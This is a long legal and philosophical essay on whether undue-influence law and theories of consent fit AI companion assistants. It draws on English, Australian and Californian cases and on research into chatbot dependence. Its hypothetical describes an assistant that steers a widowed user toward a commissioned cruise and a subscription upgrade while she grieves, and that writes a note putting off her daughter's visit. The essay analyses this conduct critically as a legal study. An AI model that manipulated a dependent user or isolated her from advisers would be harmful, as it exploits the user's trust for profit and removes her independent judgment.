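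OpenAI promises never to sell users' data to advertisers, but that wording does not cover the sale of a whole business. The Stanford brief would require informed consent before a company sold data to third parties, but it covers only agents acting with delegated authority. It would not have covered Character.AI, which offered conversation. Marks's duty of confidentiality fits better because it extends to AI companions and protects what users share from unauthorized disclosure or monetization.

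The sale of a companion agent could also include saved logins and standing permissions to spend. A new owner might introduce commissions that the old one had refused, while the companion kept its name, its voice and its memory of the user's late husband. The law could require that permissions lapse on the day of the sale and that the buyer ask for them again under its own name. It could also bar the seller from transferring a user's history without that user's consent. In a bankruptcy, creditors would probably get less money for a companion without its memories, and users who missed the request could lose a companion they had wanted to keep.

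## Undue influence law applied to AI assistants

A duty of loyalty would restrain Ruth's provider before it took a commission, but for AI agents that duty is still mostly a proposal. The much older law of undue influence applies afterward, letting a court undo a gift or contract when someone else's influence displaced the person's free judgment. In 1807 Lord Eldon, an English judge, described the question as "how the intention was produced." Ruth's confirmations show only that she approved the purchases, not how she came to want them.

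### Miss Allcard's £8,000

In 1871 Miss Allcard, the daughter of a wealthy merchant, joined an Anglican sisterhood and gave it all she had, about £8,000 in money and shares. She left in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic, and some years later she sued the superior, Miss Skinner, to get the money back. According to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, she pleaded that she had been under the spell of strong religious feeling and had received no separate and independent advice. But The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the evidence showed she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer.

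In *Allcard v. Skinner* (1887), Lord Justice Cotton of the English Court of Appeal sorted claims of undue influence into two groups (quoted in Faraoni, 2024, *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*). In the first, someone has gained a benefit through fraud or another wrongful act. In the second, the court intervenes without finding a wrongful act, to stop people from abusing a relationship that gives them influence. The second group would matter a great deal in a case about software, where it may be hard to find anyone who meant harm.

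Allcard still lost. She sued about six years after leaving the sisterhood, and most of the judges thought that was too late. The official report lists the case under *laches*, the legal term for unreasonable delay.

### How the presumption works

Influence usually happens in private, so a claimant can rarely produce a witness to it. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, explained how a claimant can win without one. The eight appeals arose from cases in which wives had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. In seven of them, the bank tried to take possession of the home, and the wife argued that her husband had used undue influence to get her signature. Lord Nicholls gave the leading speech.

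The claimant must first show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained ascendancy over her. For a few relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, courts assume the influence and allow nobody to dispute it. These relationships don't include husband and wife, or an AI assistant and its user. Everyone else must prove the trust, but the courts have refused to limit the kinds of relationship that can qualify. One of Lord Nicholls's examples is a secretary-companion who took advantage of her elderly employer, which is about the closest human case to a companion agent.

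The claimant must also show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Lord Nicholls took the test from *Allcard*, where Lord Justice Lindley asked whether a gift was too large for friendship, charity or other ordinary motives to account for it. Without this requirement, courts would have to treat every birthday present from a child to a parent as suspect.

If she proves both, the court can infer undue influence, and the burden of producing evidence shifts to the other party. The worse the transaction was for her, the better his explanation has to be. He can rebut the inference by showing that she used her own free judgment, usually with evidence that she had independent advice, given separately from the person influencing her by someone with no stake in the transaction. Lawyers call this the presumption of undue influence. It is only a way of handling evidence, and a claimant who can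 prove actual pressure does not need it.

Maitland Chambers' *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors* (2013) summarizes a case in which the influential party could also legally act for the other. A mother gave her daughter and son-in-law money to buy a property, which wiped out gifts that her will had left to her sons and others. The daughter was her mother's sole attorney. The judge found no evidence that the daughter had coerced her mother or turned her against her sons, which ruled out actual undue influence. He still had to consider presumed undue influence, which doesn't require such evidence.

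### A solicitor's warning that changed nothing

Lord Nicholls pointed out that a person may fully understand a large gift and still make it under another's influence. Advice can therefore inform someone without freeing her from that influence.

The High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) concerned two agreements that a woman signed, one before her wedding and one after. Ms. Thorne, a 36-year-old from Eastern Europe with no substantial assets, met Mr. Kennedy, a 67-year-old property developer worth over $18 million, online in 2006. (Both names are pseudonyms.) She moved to Australia to marry him. About 11 days before the wedding, he told her that they were going to see solicitors about an agreement and that he would call off the wedding if she didn't sign it. An independent solicitor advised her not to sign. She understood the advice to mean that it was the worst agreement the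 solicitor had ever seen. She signed it four days before the wedding and signed a nearly identical one afterward.

The judges unanimously set both agreements aside. *Thorn in the Side of Prenuptial Agreements?* (Barnett, 2017) reports that they all relied on unconscionable conduct, a related doctrine about exploiting someone's serious disadvantage, and that all but two also found undue influence. Ms. Thorne had depended on Mr. Kennedy for everything and believed she had no choice.

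The warning she got was very blunt, and it came from a professional who had no obligation to Mr. Kennedy. A provider that relied on a pop-up asking Ruth whether she was sure would have a much weaker case than he did.

### What a lender has to do

In the *Etridge* appeals the banks had not influenced anybody. The question was when a bank should lose its security because of what a husband had said at home, and the Lords answered it with a procedure. Whenever somebody guarantees another's debt for reasons that aren't commercial, the bank is "put on inquiry." The phrase is a misnomer, as Lord Nicholls admitted, because the bank does not have to inquire into anything. In the case of a wife, it has to take these steps:

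1. Write to the wife directly. The bank tells her that it will require a solicitor's written confirmation that she has had the documents explained to her, and that the purpose is to prevent her from disputing them later. It asks her to choose a solicitor, and waits for her own reply.
2. Send the solicitor the financial facts, which normally include the husband's debts, the purpose of the new loan and its terms. If the husband will not allow this, the transaction cannot go ahead.
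3. Tell the solicitor about any suspicion that the husband has misled her or that she isn't acting freely.
4. Obtain the solicitor's written confirmation.

The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without her husband present, and explain in plain language that she could lose her home. He must tell her that the decision is hers alone and check that she wants to proceed. He has no general veto, so she may sign a foolish guarantee. He may also be her husband's solicitor, provided there is no conflict of interest, because the Lords thought a separate solicitor would cost too much.

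A bank that follows these steps can normally enforce the guarantee even if the husband abused his wife's trust. The Lords accepted this because otherwise banks or solicitors would have to question wives about their marriages, which would be expensive and would outrage most wives. Four of the seven wives resisting banks, though not Mrs. Etridge, won their appeals, three of them in cases that had not yet gone to a full trial.

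In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), the UK Supreme Court extended the procedure. Catherine Waller-Edwards and her partner had remortgaged their home for £384,000, of which £39,500 was to clear his car loan and credit card. The lower courts looked at the loan as a whole and treated it as joint borrowing. The Supreme Court instead held that a bank must follow the procedure whenever more than a trivial part of a joint loan pays off one partner's own debts. If the bank doesn't, the other partner can have the transaction set aside against it. The judges wanted a clear test that a bank could apply from the face of the transaction, without estimating how much influence one partner had over the other.

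A similar procedure for purchases through companion agents would have to be far cheaper, since a lawyer's fee might equal a good part of the price of a cruise. Another company's AI could explain the terms and compare prices for almost nothing, but it is doubtful that a court would count that as independent advice. An older judgment that Lord Nicholls quoted requires an independent "person," free from any interest in the transaction. The Lords also allowed a shared solicitor only because he owes professional duties to the wife herself, and a chatbot owes no such duties to the user it advises.

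### Overpersuasion in California

American courts can find undue influence without a relationship of trust. On June 10, 1964, police arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher in California, on charges of homosexual activity. The next day, when he had gone 40 hours without sleep, the district superintendent and the principal of his school came to his apartment. By his account, they told him that they wanted to help, that there was no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicize the arrest unless he resigned at once. He signed a resignation. The criminal charges were dismissed in July, but the district refused to take him back.

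In the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the judges found no duress or fraud in his complaint but allowed his claim of undue influence to go ahead. They did not decide whether his account was true. They described undue influence as excessive pressure on someone who is vulnerable to it, and a brief weakness is enough, such as exhaustion or emotional anguish. Overpersuasion, they wrote, usually shows several of seven signs:

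- The persuader raises the matter at an unusual or inappropriate time.
- The parties complete it in an unusual place.
- The persuader insists on finishing at once.
- The persuader dwells on the dangers of delay.
- Several people work on one.
- The person has no outside advisers.
- The persuader claims that there is no time to consult any.

Ruth's assistant might show two of the factors on the court's list, since it talks to her in the middle of the night and nobody else takes part. Unlike a salesman with only one evening, it has no need to hurry her, because it can mention ships every few days until she warms to the idea. The court's list describes high-pressure selling, so patient influence would score low on it. The list would fit some of the romantic companions in Chen and Hiniker's interviews much better, especially those that threatened and demanded answers.

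The court also warned that people cannot use the doctrine to escape a bargain they merely regret. For example, a woman who buys a dress on impulse cannot cancel the sale just because the saleswoman "used all her wiles."

A newer California definition is better suited to slow influence. It is part of the state's law on the abuse of elders (people aged 65 or over) and dependent adults. Counsel Stack's *California § 15610.70* traces it to a 2013 statute. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, undue influence is excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will, causes her to act or refrain from acting, and "results in inequity." A court must consider all four factors in the table. The right-hand column applies them to Ruth, assuming she lives in California.

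| Factor | Evidence that the statute mentions | Ruth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability of the victim | Age, illness, distress, isolation, dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known | She is 74, widowed and talks to the assistant two hours a day, all of which the provider's records show |
| Apparent authority of the influencer | Status as a fiduciary, relative, care provider, spiritual adviser or expert | The list is open-ended, so a trusted persona that also manages her bookings might qualify |
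| Actions or tactics | Affection, haste, secrecy, control over information or over contact with others | Most of what she knows about the cruise came from the assistant, which also wrote to put off her daughter |
| Equity of the result | Financial consequences, departure from earlier intentions, value received | It depends on her savings, on whether she had ever wanted a cruise, and on whether she needed the new plan |

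Under this statute, an unfair result alone does not prove undue influence. But the definition covers causing someone to refrain from an act as well as to do one, and it mentions control over the victim's contact with others, so this is the only rule here that directly addresses the note to Ruth's daughter.

### Four obstacles

The law professors Jeannie Paterson and Elise Bant have begun to connect the doctrine with AI. In the abstract of *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) welcome the expertise and personalization these systems offer but raise a concern about undue influence "via AI" on users' choices. They note that the doctrine generally applies to influence between humans, and that AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined. No court appears to have applied undue influence to an AI system yet, although a ruling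 in a small case could easily go unnoticed.

Software isn't a legal person, so Ruth cannot sue her assistant or recover money from it. She could argue instead that the provider, which is a legal person, influenced her "via" the assistant, to use Paterson and Bant's word. The provider defines the assistant's purposes and takes the profit. Odorizzi's opponent was also an organization, and it acted through two officials. An assistant is not an official, however, so a judge would have to accept that what it writes counts as the company's conduct. That seems fair when the company designed the persona and collects the commission. It would be much harder to justify with OpenClaw, where the user may have written the persona herself.

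A company that gives its product a name and a sympathetic manner invites trust, and it should not be able to disown that trust when a customer acts on it. A provider could object that Ruth trusts her assistant and has hardly thought about the company. But Miss Allcard was presumably devoted to God and the rules of her order as much as to Miss Skinner, the superior who received the money, and she could still sue Miss Skinner.

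The provider may also not have intended the bias toward cruises, if it arose in training. How much the lack of intent matters depends on the purpose of the doctrine. A student summary from Oxford University Press gives two justifications for the doctrine, the claimant's defective consent and the defendant's wrongdoing, and reports that recent cases favor the second. Lord Nicholls likewise said that undue influence means influence that someone has misused.

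Misuse does not require a plan. In Lord Nicholls's account, a trusted party abuses his influence when he puts his own interests first, even without overt persuasion. A provider that lets commissions affect its recommendations has done this, whatever its engineers intended. As for Ruth's vulnerability, California law requires only that the influencer should have known of it, and a company that stores months of conversation about her dead husband can hardly claim it had no reason to know. The reply is weakest when the provider earns nothing from the purchase. If an assistant on a flat fee talked Ruth into a cruise only through its tendency to please users, she would need a court that gave more weight to her consent than to the company's conduct.

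The cruise line may have done nothing except accept a booking. English courts traditionally released a claimant from a contract with a third party only if the third party knew about the misconduct. Guarantees are an exception because the bank can see that a guarantor takes on a debt and gets nothing in return. A passenger gets a cruise, so an ordinary booking should not put the cruise line on inquiry.

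A cruise line that pays a companion's provider commission on each sale is a less innocent party, because it is in effect paying for the persuasion. Ruth's lawyer could argue that the assistant was selling on the cruise line's behalf. The lawyer could also ask for a new bright-line rule that a seller is put on inquiry whenever it pays commission to the provider of a companion agent. That would extend the law considerably, since even Lord Nicholls's broadest statement covers only guarantees. A seller that pays no commission should probably keep the contract, because a small hotel, for example, cannot know how a guest who booked through a website came to want the room.

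The last obstacle is Ruth's own permission. A person who authorizes an agent is normally bound by what it does within its authority. If the assistant went beyond its permissions, Ruth may not need to prove undue influence. In one of the *Etridge* appeals, on the evidence so far, a solicitor had dealt with the bank on behalf of a Mrs. Wallace, who had not engaged him. Lord Nicholls said that a stranger's acts do not bind the supposed client, unless she had let him appear to have her authority, and that the bank should claim against the stranger. With an assistant, the seller would presumably claim against the provider, or the user might have to pay because she had connected the assistant to her card.

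If the assistant kept within its permissions, Ruth would have to challenge the permission by arguing that she gave it under undue influence. A court could set the permission aside as between her and the provider. That would not automatically release her from the cruise, because undue influence makes a contract *voidable*, meaning it remains valid until a court or the injured party undoes it. An innocent seller who relied on the permission in the meantime would have a good defense.

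### Sleeping pills at the usual price

Faraoni doubts that the law of undue influence can deal with what the thesis calls "computational manipulation," in which software uses personal data to steer people's decisions without their noticing. The main example is a hypothetical father who sleeps badly, disapproves of pills and wears a smartwatch. A company that sells sleeping pills works out that he buys things when he is worried about his baby's safety, so it shows him true news stories about accidents involving babies and tired parents. When he has had several bad nights and is about to take the baby on a long drive, it sends him an advertisement about strong men who sleep well and protect their families. He follows the link to a soothing blue website that fills in his details, and he buys the pills at a normal price, without having been told anything false.

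Faraoni gives three reasons why undue influence law would not help this man. The man never noticed the influence, so he had no relationship with its source. The decided cases involved relationships between humans. And an ordinary purchase at an ordinary price does not call for an explanation. The law on unconscionable conduct would not help him either, since it normally requires a bargain bad enough to shock the court.

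A companion changes the first reason, because Ruth knows she is talking to her assistant and confides in it daily, which is the kind of trust the doctrine has always dealt with. The second reason describes past cases but need not govern future ones, since the Lords firmly refused to draw up a closed list of relationships. The third applies fully to Ruth, because assistants mostly buy groceries, tickets and subscriptions, which a rule designed for houses and fortunes will rarely cover.

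*AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (Faraoni, 2026) asks whether contracts produced in this way are valid in England and Wales, where the European Union's ban on manipulative AI does not apply. A related book, *Contract Law and Computational Manipulation*, calls the subject a legal "grey area" and proposes making the buyer's motive relevant. An English court would currently ask whether the father meant to buy pills and ignore why he wanted them. Under the proposal, the contract would be invalid if the software had manufactured or exploited his motive.

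Courts have good reason to leave motives out, since the other party usually can't see them. A shopkeeper does not know why a customer wants pills. But the company in the example knew, because it had chosen which worry to target. The proposal is therefore fairer to sellers than it sounds, provided it applies only to those who did the targeting. It would still require distinguishing manipulation from good advertising. Tjong Tjin Tai observes in *Contract Law and Persuasive Design* that contract law has always tolerated salesmanship, and that hardly anyone has explained why or where the tolerance should stop.

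### Ruth's claims

If Ruth's daughter visited in the spring after all, saw the bank statements, and took her mother to a lawyer, Ruth would have an advantage that the *Etridge* wives lacked, because her conversations exist in writing. Lord Nicholls thought it impossible to investigate what a husband and wife say to each other at home. If the provider has kept Ruth's conversations and the court orders it to hand them over, the judge can read how the cruise first came up and what Ruth had been talking about just before.

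The subscription upgrade is probably her best claim. The provider both had the influence and received the money, so her claim wouldn't be against an innocent seller. The transcripts could prove her trust. The difficulty is the size of the transaction. Paying $250 a month looks odd if her old plan already did everything she wanted, but the company would compare it to a professional's reasonable fees, which Lord Nicholls gave as an example of a payment that needs no explanation. It would also point out any extra features she used. If the court thought the sum too small for the presumption of undue influence, she would have to prove from the transcripts that the assistant had actually abused her trust, perhaps by offering the upgrade while she was upset.

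If Ruth won, the court could cancel the plan and order the provider to return her fees, probably minus an amount for the service she had used. Miss Allcard similarly left about £2,000 out of her claim to cover her board and lodging. Ruth can cancel future payments without a lawyer, so she would be suing over past ones. After six months these would total $1,500, less than most lawyers would charge to sue.

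The cruise costs more but gives her a weaker claim. Widows take cruises for ordinary reasons. Spending $4,800 on one needs no explanation if Ruth has half a million dollars and has always liked the sea, but a judge would want an explanation if that is a third of her savings and she gets seasick. She could ask the court to undo the contract and order a refund, but the cruise line would have to repay her only if it knew of the influence or if the court accepted one of the arguments about commission. Otherwise she would have to claim the commission from the provider, which would be $480 at an assumed rate of 10%. The court might add compensation for the rest of her loss, though that goes further than undoing a transaction.

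Timing matters more to a claim over the cruise than to one over the upgrade. Before the ship leaves, the cruise line can resell Ruth's cabin. Afterward she cannot give the holiday back, and the line would argue that she accepted the contract by sailing. Delay counts against a claimant mainly once she is free of the influence, as Miss Allcard was when she left the sisterhood. If Ruth was still talking to the assistant every day when she boarded, a court should be slower to treat her sailing as free acceptance of the contract.

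The doctrine cannot undo the note to Ruth's daughter, because undue influence sets aside transactions, and declining a visit creates no contract and transfers no property. Some messages do have legal effect, such as Odorizzi's resignation, a short written statement that he handed to his superiors and that the court was willing to let him take back. If Ruth's assistant had persuaded her to resign from a job by email, or to release somebody from a debt, she could ask for the same remedy. For a private message, a court could at most order the provider to stop sending more of them, and it would need another legal basis, such as California's law on elder abuse. Still, the note might be useful evidence in the other two claims, because it shows the assistant turning away the one person who could have given Ruth independent advice.

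## Whether a dependent user's approval is consent

A court may examine Ruth's approval months later, but her provider has to decide the same evening whether it counts as consent. An approval normally does if the person has the capacity to decide, has the relevant information and decides voluntarily. Ruth manages her own affairs. Even if the screen showed her the ship, the price and the commission, she might have found it hard to say no, because the assistant is her only company after ten at night and she may feel that it will grow cooler toward her if she keeps turning down its ideas.

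Consent can be valid even when refusing would have serious consequences. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. By that definition, a patient who agrees to heart surgery because she would otherwise die does not choose voluntarily, yet her surgeon may still operate. He did not cause her illness, and he cannot make refusal safer. An assistant's provider can make refusal safer, because it decides how the assistant behaves after the user refuses. Ruth's approval is therefore doubtful if she agrees because she fears for the relationship, and if the company that profits from her approval caused that fear or could easily have removed it.

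People often agree to things to please each other. A husband who books a cruise mainly because his wife wants one has still consented, and his wife gets a holiday. Ruth's case is different because the assistant she wanted to please gets nothing, and the commission goes to a company she never meant to please.

### How dependent users become

Psychologists use "attachment" more strictly than most people do. In their sense, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, explores the world more confidently because of them, and suffers when they are apart. A behavioral addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing despite real harm. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo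 and their colleagues applied such definitions to 12 studies of robots and chatbots from 2010 to 2025. They concluded that the studies showed meaningful bonds but neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction.

That conclusion rests on the evidence so far, much of which could not have settled the question. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI, but only three measured it as an emotional bond. The 12 studies were also an incomplete set, because the records of the team's first search were lost.

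Other researchers do see addiction. According to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), a team at the university compared 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioral addiction, such as conflict and relapse. The team believes it has made "a strong case for AI addiction," but it chose posts whose writers already called themselves addicted or worried that they were, so its findings don't show how common such addiction is. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), by contrast, describes a 21-day trial in which researchers assigned 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming.

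A user's consent can be in doubt whether or not dependence is a disorder. An employee who lends her boss money because she is afraid to refuse has no disorder, but her agreement still counts for little as consent. The test is whether users feel guilt, obligation or fear of loss when they try to refuse, and some evidently do.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected 895,600 Reddit posts and used GPT-4o-mini to pick out those that teenagers had probably written. Their final set contained 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, which the researchers paraphrased to protect the writers. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot wasn't real. Another kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. This second user knew the price and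 what the plan included, and more information would not have made it easier to stop paying.

The study cannot show how many teenagers feel this way, because its search favored posts about attachment and distress, its software looked first for quotations about dependence, and nobody checked the writers' ages. Posts written after the fact also cannot prove that a chatbot caused the distress. But they are good evidence that people can feel obliged to a chatbot while knowing exactly what it is, since even a few honest posts are enough to establish that.

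### What the trials can show about cause

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and in whether they discussed personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked.

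The best-known result is that people who spent longer with ChatGPT finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat, so heavy use may have made them dependent, or people who were becoming dependent may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier or more dependent than they would otherwise have been.

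The differences between the assigned groups were small. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed, and people given personal subjects were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own. Among heavy users, those given impersonal subjects were more dependent than those who chose their own. Users may therefore become dependent on an assistant that mostly helps with errands, even if they rarely discuss their feelings with it. Overall dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week, and average use was only 5.3 minutes a day.

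The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, which randomly assigned participants to friendlier or colder models, is stronger evidence about cause. Participants grew sadder at parting even as they felt less understood by the AI, and that feeling of being understood fell faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People who discussed personal matters also relied on the AI more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. This seems to conflict with the MIT and OpenAI trial, where personal subjects were associated with less dependence, but that trial compared them with free conversation and measured distress and need, not whether people acted on the AI's advice.

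Neither trial lasted longer than a month. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it more intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and confided in it more, including people who had not started using it for companionship. Sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being, mainly through less time spent with other people. However, the researchers measured that time only in the second survey, so spending less time with people could just as easily have led to more chatbot use. Heavier users were also less likely to return for the second survey, although the researchers tried to correct for this.

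A quarter of those who did return, 108 people, had stopped using Character.AI. Most chatbot habits are evidently not impossible to break.

These studies did not test purchases either, and they give no reason to treat heavy use as proof of dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can mean casual enjoyment for one person and a central source of comfort for another. Ruth might be spending two hours a day with the assistant instead of listening to the radio. Her reaction to a week without it would reveal more, as would the number of times she has turned down its suggestions. If she is dependent, another company's product may not help, because, as *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* observes, a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion.

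### Why a therapist can't rely on a client's yes

Psychotherapists also spend hours listening to people who may come to depend on them, and their profession does not treat a client's agreement as sufficient. The American Psychological Association's 2017 ethics code states, "Psychologists do not engage in sexual intimacies with current therapy clients/patients." The rule makes no exception for clients who agree, and the ban continues for at least two years after therapy ends.

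The rules on business are looser. A psychologist must avoid a second relationship with a client, such as becoming his business partner, if it could reasonably be expected to impair her judgment or risk exploiting him. But the code accepts harmless overlaps, such as the only psychologist in a small town buying groceries from a client. Psychologists may not ask current clients for testimonials or approach them in person, uninvited, to solicit business. The ban on solicitation applies whether they act "directly or through agents," which presumably meant human agents.

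Not all of the reasons for these rules apply to software. A client has told the therapist his weaknesses but knows little about her. This imbalance is greater with a companion, which may hold a searchable record of every bad night. A client may also fear that he will lose his treatment if he refuses the therapist. Ruth could have the same fear about her assistant. However, its provider could promise that it would never withdraw warmth after a refusal and could build it to keep that promise, whereas a therapist could not guarantee how she would feel.

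Therapists who profit from a client's decisions also give worse advice about those decisions. This reason applies almost unchanged to AI assistants, because the hotel example showed that a commission can bias a ranking system in the same way, even though software has no greed.

The part of the rule that bars intimacy is a poor fit for romantic companions. Therapy often stirs up feelings that belong to a parent or a former lover, and a therapist who acts on them ruins the treatment the client came for. An adult who subscribes to a romantic companion came for the romance, so a ban would abolish the product without protecting any treatment. This argument doesn't apply to a companion sold as a therapist. Huntington, in *AI Companions and Family Law*, notes that the law requires people who do mental health work to have expertise and a license, while companions marketed for therapy have not faced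 similar requirements.

Therapists charge dependent clients every week, but the code requires them to agree on fees as early as feasible and to end therapy once the client clearly no longer needs it. By analogy, the subscription Ruth chose in her first week raises little difficulty. An upgrade that the assistant proposes during a conversation about her husband is much closer to the uninvited sales approach that the code forbids. Booking a train she asked for, which earns the provider nothing extra, is like a therapist buying groceries from a client.

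### Hidden influence and chosen trust

Philosophers disagree about what would make Ruth's approval defective. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. Persuasion, by contrast, openly offers reasons, and coercion openly removes the acceptable alternatives. This definition explains well what is wrong with an undisclosed commission, or with an assistant that has learned to bring up ships when Ruth is feeling low, since she could allow for the influence if she saw how it worked.

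Susser and colleagues' account explains the guilty teenager less well, because the pressure was in plain sight. They could reply that a user who notices the guilt may not realize that a company could have designed the chatbot not to cause it. That is true of many users, but telling them would not necessarily make the guilt go away. Manipulation, as used here, therefore also covers openly exploiting a weakness.

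Philosophers who hold a relational view of autonomy observe that people learn to make decisions through others and continue to need them. A person can therefore depend on someone and still govern her own life, but the kind of dependence matters. In *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), Marina Oshana argues that autonomy requires social conditions that leave a person real power over her life, so someone who is subservient is not autonomous even if she is content. On this view, Ruth's approval is suspect if she could not in practice refuse, however happy she is with the cruise. This demanding standard would also cast doubt on decisions made in most monasteries and many marriages.

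Andrea Westlund requires less in *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009). A person may defer to someone else and remain autonomous if she is ready to answer for her choices when others question them. Ruth would pass this test if she could tell her daughter why she wants to go to sea and take the objections seriously, even if she still booked the cruise. Because the test depends on someone questioning her, the note that put off her daughter's visit did more damage to Ruth's autonomy than its polite wording suggests.

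An opposing view is that adults may trust whomever they like. People follow priests, spouses and stockbrokers without good evidence, and nobody makes them justify it. A woman who prefers an assistant's judgment to her own may even be right, since it can compare fares better than she can. Joel Feinberg defended a version of this view in *Harm to Self* (1986). He allowed interference with a self-regarding choice only when the choice was not voluntary enough, and he required more voluntariness as the risk grew and the harm became harder to reverse. By his standard, approval from a tired user is enough for ordering a pizza but perhaps not for committing a third of their savings.

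People's freedom to trust a machine is worth protecting, and protecting it is a reason to object to some providers. Someone who chooses to trust an assistant should be able to find out whom it works for and to stop trusting it without being punished. An AI companion that acts hurt when its user refuses something interferes with that choice.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between serving what a person wants now and what she wants to want. Its example is handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but is trying to quit. If Ruth once asked her assistant not to discuss spending late at night, holding her to that request respects her own decision. The article proposes hypotheses for others to test, including that companions reduce autonomy, so it supports the distinction better than it supports any claim about how often companions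 ignore it.

How much a user's approval can justify therefore depends on what she is approving. Ruth's approval is enough for a provider to book her a train if it gains nothing from the booking. Her approval is weaker support for a sale that pays the provider, because the provider controls both the relationship that makes it hard for her to refuse and the suggestion she would have to refuse. A provider that wants to rely on her approval for such a sale should first make it easy for her to refuse, or give up the commission.

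### Early, distressed and routine approvals

Ruth's approvals also differ in when and how she gave them.

| Approval | Example | What it supports | When to ask again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing permission from before the attachment | In her first week, she lets the assistant reorder groceries and answer messages | The errands she had in mind then | When she begins to confide in it, or the errands change in kind |
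| Approval in distress | On her wedding anniversary, at two in the morning, she agrees to the cruise | Help with the distress itself, and steps she can easily undo | When she is calm, and before the money becomes unrecoverable |
| Routine approval | After 200 approvals, she taps once more for the upgrade | Repeats of what she has approved before | When the price, seller, recipient or provider's cut changes |

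Ruth had no relationship with the assistant to lose when she gave the early permission, which counts strongly in its favor. But she could not know what the relationship would become. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), some participants came to depend on a chatbot for advice only after it had supported them repeatedly. When Ruth let a program she had used for a week answer her messages, she was probably thinking of dentist appointments, and she did not agree to let a trusted confidant decline her daughter's visits.

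A user's early limits deserve more respect than her early permissions. If Ruth set a $200 spending cap in January and asks to lift it in June, during a conversation about a cruise, the January decision is better evidence of what she wants when nobody is influencing her. It should not bind her forever, because people change their minds. A provider could let her raise the cap at any time when no purchase is pending, so that she can decide on a general limit without being tempted by a particular purchase.

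Distress makes an approval less reliable, but it often makes the task more urgent. A woman whose sister has just died may need a flight within the hour, and an assistant that told her to calm down first would be useless and rather cruel. It helps to ask whether the action deals with the cause of the distress, as the flight does. An assistant that offers a widow a cruise on her wedding anniversary is taking advantage of her distress, and she would lose very little by waiting until morning to book.

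Routine approvals gradually lose meaning. Ruth may have read the first ten screens carefully, but by the two hundredth, her tap mostly shows that nothing has gone badly wrong so far. That is fair evidence that she is content with the groceries, but almost no evidence of what she thinks about a new kind of purchase that appears on an identical screen.

Asking the user to renew her consent works better after a change, such as a new seller, a new category of message, or a new owner of the company, than every month, because a monthly request would soon become as routine as her other approvals. A full review, perhaps once a year, would catch gradual changes, including a growing attachment to the assistant. If she misses the review, her rent and electricity payments should continue, but permissions for new kinds of spending should lapse.

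Who asks also matters. If the assistant asks Ruth whether she still wants it to handle her messages, in the persona she says goodnight to, saying no will feel like a rejection. The provider should ask outside the persona, and it could add that the assistant will behave the same whatever she answers. If true, that promise would directly address her fear of refusing.

### Help with deciding

Disability rights advocates have reason to distrust much of this argument. Courts and families have long declared people incapable for their own good, and those people have lost control of their money, homes and friendships. In 2013 Jenny Hatch, a 29-year-old Virginian with Down syndrome, went to court to leave a group home. The judge let her live with the friends she had chosen, made them her guardians for only one year, and directed them to help her make her own decisions. A rule that attached or lonely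 people cannot consent would repeat the old mistake with many more people. In a survey before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that a third of their British participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year.

Any system that sorted users automatically would also make many mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of a million users are dependent, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 40,000 dependent users and 95,000 others, so about seven in ten of the people who lost some control over their money would have been wrongly flagged. Many would never learn why their assistant had become hesitant. Wrongly treating a lonely person as dependent is insulting as well as inconvenient.

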